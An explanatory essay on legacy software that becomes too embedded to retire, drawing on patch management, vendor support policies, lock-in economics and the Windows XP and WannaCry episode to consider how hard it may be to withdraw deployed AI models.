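# Legacy software too embedded to retire, and what it implies for withdrawing AI models

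## Ending support, switching off and replacing software

Legacy software is old software that an organisation keeps using because its work depends on it. The vendor, the company that makes and maintains the software, usually sets a date when repairs will stop and expects customers to have moved to something newer by then. Often they have not. Hospitals, railways and government offices have run programs for years past that date, and vendors have occasionally resumed repairing software they had stopped supporting. AI models raise the same problem. Companies build them into products and daily work, while providers regularly retire old models and occasionally need to withdraw one quickly. How hard that could become depends on how vendors maintain software and who can stop it from running.

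### Vulnerabilities and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its maker did not intend, such as crash or expose its data. A patch is a change to installed software that corrects such a mistake. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also uses the word for changes that fix other faults or add features. Security patches, which fix vulnerabilities, matter most when support ends.

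Software needs repair even though it does not wear out, because people keep looking for mistakes in it and a mistake can go unnoticed for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) announced a programme that uses an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in widely used software. The model had already found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine running it crash that machine. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that encodes and decodes video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic sells AI models and has an interest in impressive finds, but it also reports that the maintainers of both programs have since issued patches.

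Both flaws were already in the software when somebody discovered them. Because this can happen at any time, software needs patches for as long as it runs. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that the risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, since attackers are then more likely to work out how to exploit it. Attackers can even use a patch for the current version of a program to work out where to look in an older version that shares its code.

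The number of software vulnerabilities published in a month rose from 4,235 in October 2025 to 17,004 in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which counts entries in the public catalogue where vendors and researchers register flaws. Epoch AI counts flaws by publication date, regardless of when they were discovered, and organisations differ a good deal in what they report, so the increase doesn't mean that software became four times worse in a year. More likely, people are finding and reporting more existing flaws with the help of AI models. This is bad for programs that no longer get patches, because their unrepaired flaws probably come to light faster than they used to.

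A patch does nothing until someone installs it, which is often the job of the operator, the organisation that runs the software. The operator has to obtain the patch, check that it is genuine, preferably test it, install it and perhaps restart the machine. Souppaya and Scarfone describe a long-running conflict within organisations between security staff, who want patches installed quickly, and the people who run the business, who worry about scheduled downtime and the risk that a patch will break something. In heavily regulated fields where a fault could injure someone, the manufacturer may require long testing and certification before customers update. Delay also makes later patching harder, because a new patch may depend on earlier ones the operator skipped. RIA, Estonia's state authority for information systems, reports in *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities* that attackers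 that year were still exploiting flaws on unpatched machines years after the flaws became public.

### What a vendor promises

A product's support period is the time during which its vendor promises to keep fixing it. Microsoft's *Fixed Lifecycle Policy*, which covers many of its business programs and some of its consumer ones, is typical. Microsoft sets the timetable when it launches the product. For at least five years, under Mainstream Support, customers get security patches and other fixes and can request design changes. Some products then enter Extended Support, in which security patches continue at no extra cost but Microsoft no longer takes requests for changes. Microsoft's *Overview* gives five years as the usual length of each phase, so a product with both phases has about ten years from launch to end of support.

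The name of that second phase can mislead, because "extended support" more broadly means fixes that a vendor sells, or gives to some customers, after the general end date. Microsoft offers those separately as Extended Security Updates, which a Microsoft glossary (2020) describes as a last resort for customers who have to keep running an old product. The scheme lasts three years at most and covers only flaws that Microsoft rates critical or important.

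Vendors have largely chosen how long to support their products, but the European Union is limiting that choice through its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software. The Act's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes guidance from the European Commission that "five years is a floor, not a default". The manufacturer must also tell buyers, at the time of purchase, the month and year support will end. If it learns during the support period that the product falls short of the Act's security requirements, it must correct the fault at once or, where appropriate, withdraw or recall the product. The law will apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to the European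 Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

Under Article 13, a company that has released a substantially changed version of its software may fix vulnerabilities in the latest version alone. This applies only if users of earlier versions can move to the latest one free of charge and without spending money to adapt their hardware and other software.

### Three acts and who decides them

A program's "end of life" can mean that the vendor ends support, that somebody switches the program off, or that the operator replaces it. Different parties carry out these acts, which need not happen together, though people often speak of "end of life" as a single event.

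When a vendor ends support for a program, the program keeps running as before, which makes the date easy to ignore. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines a device as unsupported once its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects and no longer issues fixes, whether or not the device still works. Similarly, Article 13 of the European law requires the manufacturer to notify users that the support period is over, where technically feasible, but not to stop the product from working.

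An operator that keeps using software after support ends loses the best remedy for its vulnerabilities. Souppaya and Scarfone note that only a patch or an upgrade can remove a vulnerability completely while leaving the program's functions intact. The operator can still cut the machine off from the rest of the network, disable the feature that contains the flaw, or accept the risk. One of their sample categories is old industrial equipment that nobody can patch any more and where a break-in would do serious harm. The operator protects it with network isolation and physical security. They advise such operators to review periodically whether the equipment is still worth the cost of protecting it.

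Many organisations kept running Windows XP after Microsoft ended support for it in 2014. In 2017 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for it, meaning a security fix released outside the normal schedule or to users no longer entitled to one. Souppaya and Scarfone tell operators to assume that unsupported software will never be patched. That is a sensible assumption for planning, although a vendor may still choose to release a patch.

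Switching software off means stopping it from running. If it runs on the operator's own machines, the operator normally decides when to do this. The vendor can switch it off only if it has a kill switch, which is code or a control that stops the software on a set date or on command. For example, Adobe ended support for Flash Player, which ran animations and games in web browsers, on 31 December 2020, and blocked Flash content from running in it from 12 January 2021.

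Replacing software is up to the operator. The vendor can urge its customers to move and sell them the successor, but the operator has to transfer the data, retrain the staff and pay for it all, so it usually decides when, or whether, to begin. Several US states were still processing unemployment claims on systems written decades earlier in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, when claims surged in 2020.

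A government can take this decision away from operators it has authority over. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* reports on a directive that requires US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices within a set time. Edge devices are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that stand between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA acted because state-backed attackers were using such devices to get into networks. The directive binds only those agencies. CISA gives everyone else the same advice and warns that the risks of ageing devices become harder and more expensive to manage, but they can disregard it.

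### Installed, hosted and open-weight

A vendor's control over old software depends mostly on where the software runs. Installed software runs on the operator's machines, so the vendor controls little beyond the supply of patches and any switches it built in before delivery. It cannot reach a copy on a computer that never connects to the internet, and it may not know the copy exists.

Hosted software runs on the provider's machines, and the operator uses it over a network, as with most web-based email. The provider installs the patches, so Souppaya and Scarfone count a move to hosted software as one way of transferring risk to another party. But the operator can no longer choose to stay on the old version. In Microsoft's glossary, an installed product reaches "end of support", while a service reaches "retirement", defined as the end of both availability and support. Ending support for hosted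 software tends to mean switching it off, which leaves the operator with no copy to run unpatched.

Organisations that use hosted software depend on notice instead. Microsoft's *Modern Lifecycle Policy* covers its cloud services, among other products. Under it, the company gives at least 12 months' notice before ending support for a product or service without a successor, with exceptions for free services and previews. The company has committed to this notice period, but a provider is technically able to stop a hosted service the same day.

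AI models come in both forms. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training, and fairly ordinary software that uses them to produce an answer. Many commercial models are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on machines controlled by the provider or its cloud partners, and customers send requests to those machines. This lets the provider choose its customers. Anthropic gave its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

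Anybody can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so it behaves like installed software without a kill switch. The developer can take down the download page, stop publishing new versions and shut down any copy it hosts itself, but other people's copies keep working. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it has to be enforced by legal means. Many businesses use open-weight models on a hosting company's servers. For them the model is hosted software, which the hosting company can switch off even though the developer cannot.

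The closest equivalent to a software patch for an AI model is further training or a filter around the model. Anthropic, for example, describes safeguards that detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs. The provider of a hosted model can make such a change for every customer at once, but someone who runs a downloaded model can decline the new version and leave out the filter.

### How an AI model comes to sit inside other products

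Most organisations that build on a hosted model reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs call it. Suppose a software firm sells insurers a tool that summarises claim letters. The tool sends each letter to the AI provider's API, along with instructions and the name of a model. The provider runs the model and returns a summary, which the tool shows to a clerk. The developers will have worded the instructions for that model and tested the results with it, so a different model may write summaries of another length or leave out a figure that the next step needs. A cloud firm may also sit between the developers and the AI provider, reselling access to the model. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview to its partners through its own API and also through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. The insurer has a contract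 with the software firm and perhaps none with the AI provider, and the clerk may never have heard of the model. Both are still among the model's dependents, the people and organisations whose work fails or suffers if it stops. If the provider stops answering requests for that model, the tool receives an error message unless the developers have prepared a substitute.

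## What makes a system too embedded to retire

Software is embedded when other people have built it so far into their own systems and routines that removing it would cause them large costs or harm. If withdrawing an AI model causes an error in one insurer's claims tool, that is a nuisance, but the clerk can read the letters in full until the developers have tested another model. The same error in several thousand tools on one morning could hurt people, because some of those tools sort ambulance calls or check prescriptions, and a provider might well hesitate to withdraw the model.

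### The parts of embeddedness

A hospital laboratory might have used the same program for twenty years to match blood samples to patients and send the results to the wards. The easiest thing to count is the program's dependents, which include the laboratory staff, the wards, the family doctors who also receive results through it, and the billing office. A large number makes removal harder partly because dependents may have to move together. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on EH.net, describes this for railways. Trains can run through between lines with the same track width, so a railway company is reluctant to change its width unless its neighbours change too. Coordinating the move then adds to the cost of the physical work. But having many dependents doesn't by itself make software embedded. If a mobile game with ten million players closed tomorrow, most of them would play something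 else.

Switching cost is the money, time and risk of moving from one system to another. The hospital would have to buy a new program, copy twenty years of results into it, retrain the staff and probably run both programs side by side for some months to catch mistakes. Switching is risky because replacement projects can fail and leave the operator paying for two systems.

Some dependencies are not recorded anywhere. Suppose a technician wrote a short script that copies each night's results to a regional register of infections. The technician has left, the script runs on a computer under a desk, and the people at the register know only that their data come from the hospital. A survey of every department could miss the script, and the hospital might learn of it only after switching off the program that supplies the results. Providers of hosted software have a similar problem, since they can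 see which customers send requests but not who relies on those customers' products.

An operator can also know that it has a program but no longer know how the program works. Perhaps the laboratory's software adds a small correction to the potassium readings from one machine, because a programmer, now retired, found that the machine read low. If nobody wrote down the reason, the team that builds the replacement will either copy a rule it doesn't understand or leave it out and send wrong results to the wards.

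Certification can tie an operator to one version. If a regulator approved the laboratory's machines together with this program, replacing the program requires a new approval, even if the replacement is better. The approval may also cover only one operating system, in which case the hospital has to keep that too.

Finally, the patients have no contract with the software's vendor and no say in what the laboratory buys, but they suffer if results go missing. They may also suffer if the hospital keeps the program too long and someone breaks into it, so harm to third parties can be a reason either to keep a system or to retire it.

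No formula combines these parts into a score. A dispatch program with thirty users in one city may be far harder to remove than the game with ten million. Who wants to retire the system and how soon also matter, because a hospital that can't do without its laboratory program this Friday may manage without it in three years. A system is therefore too embedded to retire by a given date if stopping it then would cost more or do more harm than whoever has the power to stop it will accept.

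### Four meanings of "cannot be retired"

When people say a system cannot be retired, they may be describing different obstacles. Sometimes the developer has no technical means of retiring it. Suppose a firm gives away a program for reading electricity meters, builds in no kill switch, and later discovers that the program misreads one type of meter. Thousands of copies run on computers that never connect to the internet. The firm can't stop them, although each operator could delete its own copy in a minute. The developer of an open-weight model is in the same position. This obstacle has little to do with embeddedness, since the firm would be just as powerless if nobody relied on the copies.

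The law may forbid retirement. For example, a bank may want to scrap an old loan program but have a legal duty to produce its loan records for ten years, and only that program can open them. The bank can still stop using the program for new loans, and it can scrap the program once the records have been converted to another format. The exact wording of a law matters because it may forbid switching a program off but let the vendor end support, or the reverse.

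A system may also be too embedded to retire because retiring it would cause unacceptable harm. Suppose an ambulance service sends out its crews with a program whose vendor has gone out of business. A manager could switch it off tonight, but the staff would have to work on paper, crews would arrive later and some patients might die. If a replacement takes eighteen months to install, the service could then retire the old program without most of that harm. Whether the harm is acceptable also depends on how harmful it is to keep the program running. If the program started sending crews to the wrong addresses, the manager might decide that paper is safer.

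Most often, a system could be retired but nobody will pay to replace it. For example, a county might issue fishing licences with a program from 1994. A new program would cost 2 million, and the council would rather spend the money on road repairs. Anglers would hardly notice if the old program stopped for a month, and the county could replace it as soon as someone found the money.

One way to tell these obstacles apart is to ask what would remove them: access to the copies, a change in the law, time to build a substitute, or a budget. The obstacle can change while an operator waits. The ambulance service may have spent ten years in the county's position, able to replace its program but unwilling to pay, until the vendor failed and the lack of a funded replacement put patients in danger. "Too embedded to retire" properly describes only software whose retirement would cause unacceptable harm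 or whose operator is unwilling to pay for a replacement, because a legal bar or a lack of access can stop a vendor from retiring software that hardly anyone needs.

### Lock-in and path dependence

Path dependence, a related idea from economics, means that distant events, including accidents, still influence which technology people use today. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) illustrates it with the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine between 1867 and 1873 to stop its typebars from jamming. By the 1890s engineers had other ways to prevent jams, and some rival machines had a more sensible layout.

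But by then typists had learned to touch-type on Sholes's layout. David gives three conditions that kept it in place. A typist's training had to match the keyboard, the layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and retraining someone who had learned it was expensive. Rival manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Like the tangle around the hospital's laboratory program, this system of manufacturers, employers, typists and typing schools had no designer.

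Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance can settle such a contest. He had worked out a model of it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful with every adoption. Someone who prefers A gets a + rm from choosing A and b + rn from choosing B. Here a and b are what each technology is worth to that person before anyone has adopted it, m and n are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. That person will choose B once

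n − m > (a − b)/r.

If A starts out worth 10 points more than B to the people who prefer it, and each adoption adds 1 point to a technology's value, then once B leads by more than 10 adoptions, even those people choose B, and its lead can only grow. Arthur calls this lock-in. Everyone in the model chooses rationally, but the group can still end up with a technology that serves it less well than the other would have. A small subsidy for A won't reverse the outcome, because it would have to outweigh B's whole lead.

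Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists have drawn large conclusions from this. They agree that past choices constrain present ones. A factory uses the same machines for decades, but its owners may have expected that. Buyers may also choose sensibly and learn later that another product would have been better, which is regrettable but not a mistake they could have avoided. In their view, markets fail only if people pass over a better option that they knew about and could feasibly have adopted, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are very hard to establish. They also dispute the keyboard story.

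The argument later turned to old software. In the late 1990s companies were repairing programs that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. David had cited the likely bill, about $300 billion, as an example of what path dependence can cost. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he recounts that the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey called this small for the world economy, compared for instance with what India could gain by adopting American methods. David replied that it roughly equalled all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade. He also asked why the sceptics could assume that markets had come close to the best outcome and leave him to prove otherwise. His comparison is more useful for thinking about retirement, because an organisation that has to pay for a migration compares the bill with its own budget rather than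 with the world economy.

In this literature, lock-in implies a bad outcome. An article on FindLaw defines it as being stuck with something inferior even though better alternatives exist, people know about them, and switching costs are not high. An embedded system, by contrast, need not be inferior, and high switching costs are part of what makes it embedded. The hospital may have bought the best laboratory program available, and that program may still be the best. Path dependence can explain how a program acquired its dependents, but it explains less about what would happen to them if somebody took the program away.

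### Technical debt and "too big to fail"

Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick or untidy solution will cause later. A developer who copies the same rule into forty places to meet a deadline saves a day, but someone will have to make every later change to that rule forty times. Technical debt makes a program harder to change and often harder to replace, so it can add to embeddedness. But it describes the state of the program itself, not how much depends on it. A whole hospital may depend on a tidy, well-documented program, and the owner of a badly written one can delete it immediately if its only output is a report nobody reads.

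A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage to others that a government is likely to rescue it. Embedded software is similar in that the losses third parties would suffer put pressure on somebody to keep it running. But "too big to fail" is about a company's survival, and a product's survival is a separate matter. A vendor can go bankrupt while installed copies of its program run on for years, as in the ambulance case, and a thriving vendor can have a product it very much wants to retire. With hosted software, the product's survival depends more on the company's, because a provider that runs out of money may be unable to keep its machines running.

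### Collingridge's dilemma

If removal becomes harder as dependents accumulate, it seems best to act early, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is difficult. Early on, people can change a technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

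Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Those harms are obvious today, but change is now hard. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, link this to Arthur's lock-in. The provider of an AI model could face the same difficulty. A week after release, withdrawing the model would inconvenience a few testers, but the provider would have seen little of how it behaves in use. A year later, the provider may know of a serious fault and have a thousand products relying on the model.

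Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for in technologies like nuclear power and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. These signs fit power stations better than programs. The technician's script took an afternoon to write and shows none of them, yet it could delay the laboratory's migration by months. Genus and Stirling also complain that Collingridge never says how to determine in advance who will be affected, which for software is again the problem of unlisted dependencies.

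The main objection to the dilemma is that societies have often controlled technologies late and successfully. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites estimates that deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 under tighter controls, even though coal power was thoroughly entrenched by then. According to the article, late control works when a technology does harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant. It has also worked for aviation and nuclear power, where competent organisations run a limited number of facilities or use standardised designs, and can build precautions into equipment and training. On this view, the tension Collingridge described makes control harder but not hopeless.

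That is a good answer to the claim that late control is impossible, but it is weaker reassurance about retirement, because cleaner power stations and cars are improved versions of technologies that stayed in use. The article also finds control harder where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. Both conditions apply to a general-purpose AI model, although a hosted model at least runs on machines that its provider or a cloud partner controls.

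Croy objects to the advice to make decisions easy to correct, because doing so costs money and a developer has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee polluted air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that prediction comes in degrees, since the effects of electric cars were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of petrol cars in 1908. Developers, on this view, should keep some correctable options open without insisting that every technology be correctable. The objection is weaker against planning a program's retirement. A vendor can't know which fault will turn up, but it knows on the day of release that it will eventually want to retire the product, and it can prepare for that without predicting the reason.

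### What a year's delay is worth

Even an operator that has prepared may prefer each year to wait. In an example with invented figures, migrating to a new system costs 20 million and the interest rate is 7%, so a year's delay saves 1.4 million. Keeping the old system for that year costs the operator 0.9 million in extra maintenance and protection, so waiting leaves it 0.5 million better off. But the old system also costs third parties 1.0 million a year, perhaps through late payments and stolen data. Counting everyone, the delay saves 1.4 million and costs 1.9 million, a net loss of 0.5 million.

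| Effect of one year's delay, in millions | Migration cost steady | Migration cost rises 3% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interest saved | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Operator's cost of staying | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Rise in the cost of migration | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Result for the operator** | **+0.5** | **−0.1** |
| Cost to third parties | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Result for everyone together** | **−0.5** | **−1.1** |

The operator's decision is reasonable. Liebowitz and Margolis note that a firm will keep using an inferior technology as long as its running costs are below the full cost of the new one. If nothing changes, the operator will make the same decision each year, and after ten years third parties will have lost 10 million.

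More generally, delaying migration by a year saves money if (i − g)C > s, where C is the cost of migration, i is the interest rate, g is the rate at which that cost grows, and s is the yearly cost of keeping the old system. If the migration cost stays constant, the operator gains from waiting when that cost exceeds about 12.9 million (0.9 divided by 0.07), but everyone combined gains only when it exceeds about 27.1 million (1.9 divided by 0.07). The operator will postpone any migration that costs between those two amounts, at a net loss to everyone combined.

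Migration is likely to become more expensive, however, as people who understand the old system leave and others build more things on top of it. If the cost rises by 3% a year, waiting a year adds 0.6 million, and the operator itself is 0.1 million worse off than if it had migrated at once. That difference is small, and further delay can reverse it. After four years the migration would cost just over 22.5 million, and if keeping the old system still cost 0.9 million a year, the interest saved would be large enough to make waiting cheaper again.

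The comparison also considers only migrating now or migrating next year. An operator that could keep the old system for ever would compare the 20 million with paying 0.9 million a year indefinitely, which at 7% is worth about 12.9 million today, and would never migrate. Rising costs are a reason to migrate sooner only for operators that expect to have to move eventually, so the timing depends heavily on whether they believe the vendor's end date. If the operator also had to pay the third parties' 1.0 million, migrating at once would be its best choice in every version of the example. A year's delay would then cost it at least 1.9 million to save 1.4 million, and keeping the old system for ever would cost it 27.1 million.

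## Windows XP and the emergency patch of 2017

Microsoft launched the Windows XP operating system in 2001 and stopped selling it in 2010, according to Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015). Over those years organisations bought and wrote a great deal of software that needed XP to work. Microsoft ended support on 8 April 2014, after more than twelve years of patches instead of the usual ten. That month XP was still on almost 28% of the world's personal computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft slashed WinXP custom support prices days before axing public patches*. The usual explanations were tight budgets, inertia, the poor reception of Windows 8 and users' familiarity with XP, which they found stable.

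Nobody had an exact count of the computers still running Windows XP. Computerworld reported early in 2015 that one analytics firm estimated XP ran on 20.7% of Windows computers, or more than 300 million machines, while another put its share at 12%.

### Paying for more time

Microsoft kept writing patches for critical flaws in XP after April 2014 and sold them through custom support agreements to organisations that already had its top support plan.

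In early 2013 Microsoft was asking $200 per computer for the first year of continued XP patches, up to a maximum of $5 million for a large customer. Days before the deadline it lowered the maximum to $250,000. TechCentral.ie reported that a firm with 10,000 XP computers had just refused a $2 million offer on the advice of Daryl Ullman, a licensing consultant. The firm accepted the new price of $250,000, or $25 per computer. Ullman believed that too few customers had signed up and that Microsoft feared the consequences of an XP flaw. Michael Silver, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought Microsoft wanted to avoid public criticism if XP machines were attacked. Both were outsiders, but if they were right, Microsoft still had a stake in the safety of a product it had stopped supporting. An agreement cost at least $150,000, which was too much for most small businesses, and private users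 could not buy the patches at all.

The price doubled to $400 a computer in the second year. As Computerworld pointed out, a customer that had retired half its XP machines by then would pay the same total as in the first year. Microsoft also limited each organisation to three years of these patches, so the last agreements should have run out in the spring of 2017.

The British government bought Windows XP patches for its whole public sector in one contract. It cost £5.548 million for twelve months and also covered Office 2003 and Exchange 2003, according to Computer Weekly's *Government signs £5.5m Microsoft deal to extend Windows XP support*. Sarah Hurrell, the official responsible, said it made no sense for each organisation to pay separately for the same fixes. The previous September, about 85% of the roughly 800,000 computers in the National Health Service (NHS) had been running XP. If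 all 680,000 of them still were, the contract cost about £8 for each one, and less if XP computers in the rest of the public sector are counted. Organisations that wanted the patches had to have a "robust plan" for leaving XP within the year.

That contract lapsed in April 2015. Officials had negotiated another, but the government's technology chiefs vetoed it to force the remaining users off XP, according to Computer Weekly's *Whitehall technology chiefs vetoed new Windows XP support deal*. Departments could still buy support on their own. Sources told Computer Weekly that XP accounted for at least £2 million of the rejected deal, and it inferred from this that up to a third of the government's XP users had yet to move. The true share may have been smaller, because the same money would have covered half as many computers if Microsoft doubled the government's price per computer, as it did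 for other customers.

The US Navy needed longer to replace Windows XP. In September 2014 it told shore units to move to Windows 7 by 30 April 2015 or risk losing their network connection, and warned that ships would probably need XP patches beyond that month (U.S. Navy, *Windows XP Eradication Efforts*, 2014). In June 2015 it agreed to pay Microsoft $9.1 million for another year's support of 100,000 workstations, or about $91 each, with options that could bring the total to $30.8 million by June 2017. Crews could not take a ship's administrative network out of service for long while at sea, and delays to another contract had held up the move for some machines on shore (Bekker, *Hard Data on Windows XP Support Costs from the Navy*, 2015). A Navy spokesman also said that older applications relied on old versions of Windows, so the Navy had to keep XP until those applications were modernised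 or retired (Hackett, *Why the U.S. Navy is still paying Microsoft millions for Windows XP*, 2015).

### The first exception

Microsoft released a patch for all XP users 23 days after support ended. On 26 April 2014, Microsoft (2014) warned of a flaw in its Internet Explorer browser that attackers were already exploiting. A malicious web page could use the flaw to run code on a visitor's computer. It affected versions 6 to 11 and, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Patches CVE-2014-1776*, was the first publicly reported flaw to affect XP since support ended.

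Microsoft released a patch outside its monthly schedule on 1 May and included XP. In the announcement, reproduced in Malwarebytes' *Microsoft warns against new Internet Explorer Zero-Day UPDATED* (2014), Microsoft repeated that XP was no longer supported and that customers should move to a newer system. Microsoft presumably had to write the XP version for its paying customers anyway, so giving it to everybody else probably cost little.

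Two weeks later the normal rule applied again, and only customers with a paid agreement could get patches for XP or Office 2003. According to Qualys' *Patch Tuesday May 2014* (2014), eight of that month's ten updates from Microsoft and Adobe probably fixed flaws that also affected those products.

### How WannaCry spread

WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands money to unlock them. It was also a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link.

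WannaCry exploited a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the system Windows computers use to share files. It scanned for computers that accepted SMB connections and sent them specially constructed messages. On an unpatched machine, these messages let it run its own code and install a copy of itself, which encrypted the files and began scanning for more computers on the local network and the internet. The US National Security Agency had developed the method of attack, known as EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it in April 2017.

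Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March, almost two months before the attack, in every version of Windows it still supported, including Windows 7, the version most organisations used. The attack could not use the flaw to spread to computers that had the March patch installed.

WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a day, according to a Europol figure cited in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), the official review of how the NHS coped. Nissan and Renault stopped production at some factories. Investigators first suspected malicious emails, but Smart thinks the worm more likely got in through SMB connections that organisations had left open to the internet.

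The worm contained a kill switch. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until a security researcher registered it that same day. After that, copies that could reach the address no longer encrypted files.

### The patches of 2017 and 2019

Also on 12 May, Microsoft released the March fix for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, which it had left out of the free release. In Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks*, Phillip Misner, a manager at its security centre, called this a "highly unusual step" and said the company took it because of the potential impact on customers and their businesses.

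Microsoft had almost certainly written the XP fix well before the attack. Misner described the three systems as "in custom support only" and said Microsoft had decided to make the update broadly available, which implies that customers with a support agreement were already entitled to it. A few days later The Register, a technology news site, reported that the files' digital signatures dated from February 2017. Misner did not say when paying customers received the fix, but they probably got it in March, when users of supported versions of Windows got theirs. Microsoft could therefore have given it to all XP users two months before WannaCry.

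NHS organisations had no national agreement that entitled them to it, because the government's contract had ended in 2015. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) records that the NHS signed a new custom support agreement in June 2017, and Smart confirms that it covered XP. The three-year limit should have expired by then, so Microsoft was evidently willing to extend it.

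On 13 June 2017 Microsoft released more patches for XP and other unsupported systems, citing a heightened risk of attacks by governments or by people copying their methods. Some of the patches fixed flaws that the Shadow Brokers had published tools to exploit. Microsoft said its normal policy had not changed.

Microsoft made another exception on 14 May 2019, more than five years after support ended. The flaw, which became known as BlueKeep, was in the feature for operating a Windows computer remotely. An attacker could take over a machine without a password or any action by its user, so somebody could have built another worm. This time Microsoft patched XP before it knew of any attack. No worm on WannaCry's scale followed, although criminals later used the flaw to install software that mines cryptocurrency. It is impossible to tell how much the XP patch helped, because Microsoft patched newer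 systems the same day and many XP machines had disappeared by then. Exceptions like these may have encouraged some operators to delay leaving XP.

### The damage to the NHS

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals, ambulances and community services. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or shared data with a trust that had done so. Staff at some of these trusts went back to pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 595 GP (family doctor) practices, about 8% of the total.

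Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England, which ran the response, counted 6,912 cancelled first appointments between 12 and 18 May, including at least 139 for patients with suspected cancer. The better-known figure of about 19,000 comes from NHS England's estimate of 19,494, which adds the follow-up appointments that would normally go with those first appointments. Nobody collected figures on cancelled GP appointments. Officials told the National Audit Office that NHS organisations had reported no harm to patients and that none had paid the ransom.

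The usual cost estimate, £92 million, is even less certain. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that the NHS lost 1% of its care for a week, worth about £19 million. It added £0.5 million for computer specialists during the attack and £72 million for restoring data and systems in the following weeks. It had only a few anecdotal reports of what individual organisations had spent, so it estimated the £72 million from each organisation's size and how badly it was disrupted. More than three-quarters of the total is therefore an assumption about staff time, and the department warns that the figures are approximate.

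Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the hospitals WannaCry infected lost almost £6 million in income or activity, including 13,500 cancelled outpatient appointments, Alford reports in *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*. This does not contradict the £92 million figure, most of which is for repairing computers.

The damage could easily have been worse. A parliamentary committee, quoted in Wired-Gov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018), said the NHS was lucky that the attack came on a Friday in summer and that somebody found the kill switch fairly quickly. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believes this is because WannaCry reached those regions earlier in the day, before the researcher registered the kill-switch address.

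### How much of it was due to XP

Many people blamed XP. Krebs on Security, a widely read site about computer crime, wrote at the time that many of the organisations hit hardest still ran unsupported versions of Windows. It also repeated a British media claim that about 90% of the NHS's care facilities were using XP.

That claim seems to come from a 2016 survey by the software company Citrix, which received replies from 42 trusts. It may well have been accurate, but it counted trusts rather than machines. A trust with 5,000 computers would count as an XP user even if only one old scanner ran XP, just as a trust that ran XP on every machine would. The share of machines running XP was lower.

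| Date | XP's share in the NHS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | About 85% of PCs | Computer Weekly |
| Mid-2016 | 18% of devices | Smart |
| 12 May 2017 | About 5% of computers and medical equipment | National Audit Office |
| January 2018 | 1.8% of devices | Smart |

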